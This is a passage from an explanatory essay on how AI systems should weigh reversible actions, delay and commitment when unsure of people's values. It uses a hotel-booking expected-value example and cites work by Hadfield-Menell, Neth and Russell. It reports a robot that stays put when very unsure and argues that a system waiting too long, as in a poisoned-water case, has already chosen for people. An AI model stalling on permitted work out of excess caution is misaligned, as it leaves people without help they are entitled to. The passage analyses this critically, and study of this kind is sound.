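The result also depends on what counts as neutral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that if they scored every outcome relative to the robot's starting position, the robot tended to stay put when it was very unsure. Scoring outcomes relative to typical training routes worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps resembled the training maps.

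For the traveller, acting reversibly is often better than waiting or committing. Suppose a room has a 90% chance of being worth 30 to her and a 10% chance of being worth −20. A non-refundable booking has an expected value of 25. Waiting a week for her answer, with a 20% chance that the room sells out, is worth 21.6. A refundable booking that costs 1 more is worth 26 if she always notices a problem in time to cancel. If she notices only half the time, it is worth 25, the same as the non-refundable booking. The assistant should therefore send her photographs of the entrance, the corridor and the room with the confirmation, so that she is more likely to notice a problem in time.

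Some actions have no reversible version. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. A long delay to ask people about that plan seems well justified, even if the system is nearly sure they would agree. But the effects of delay can be irreversible too. If poison is entering a town's water, a system that waits for a complete list of what the residents value before closing the valve has already made a choice for them.
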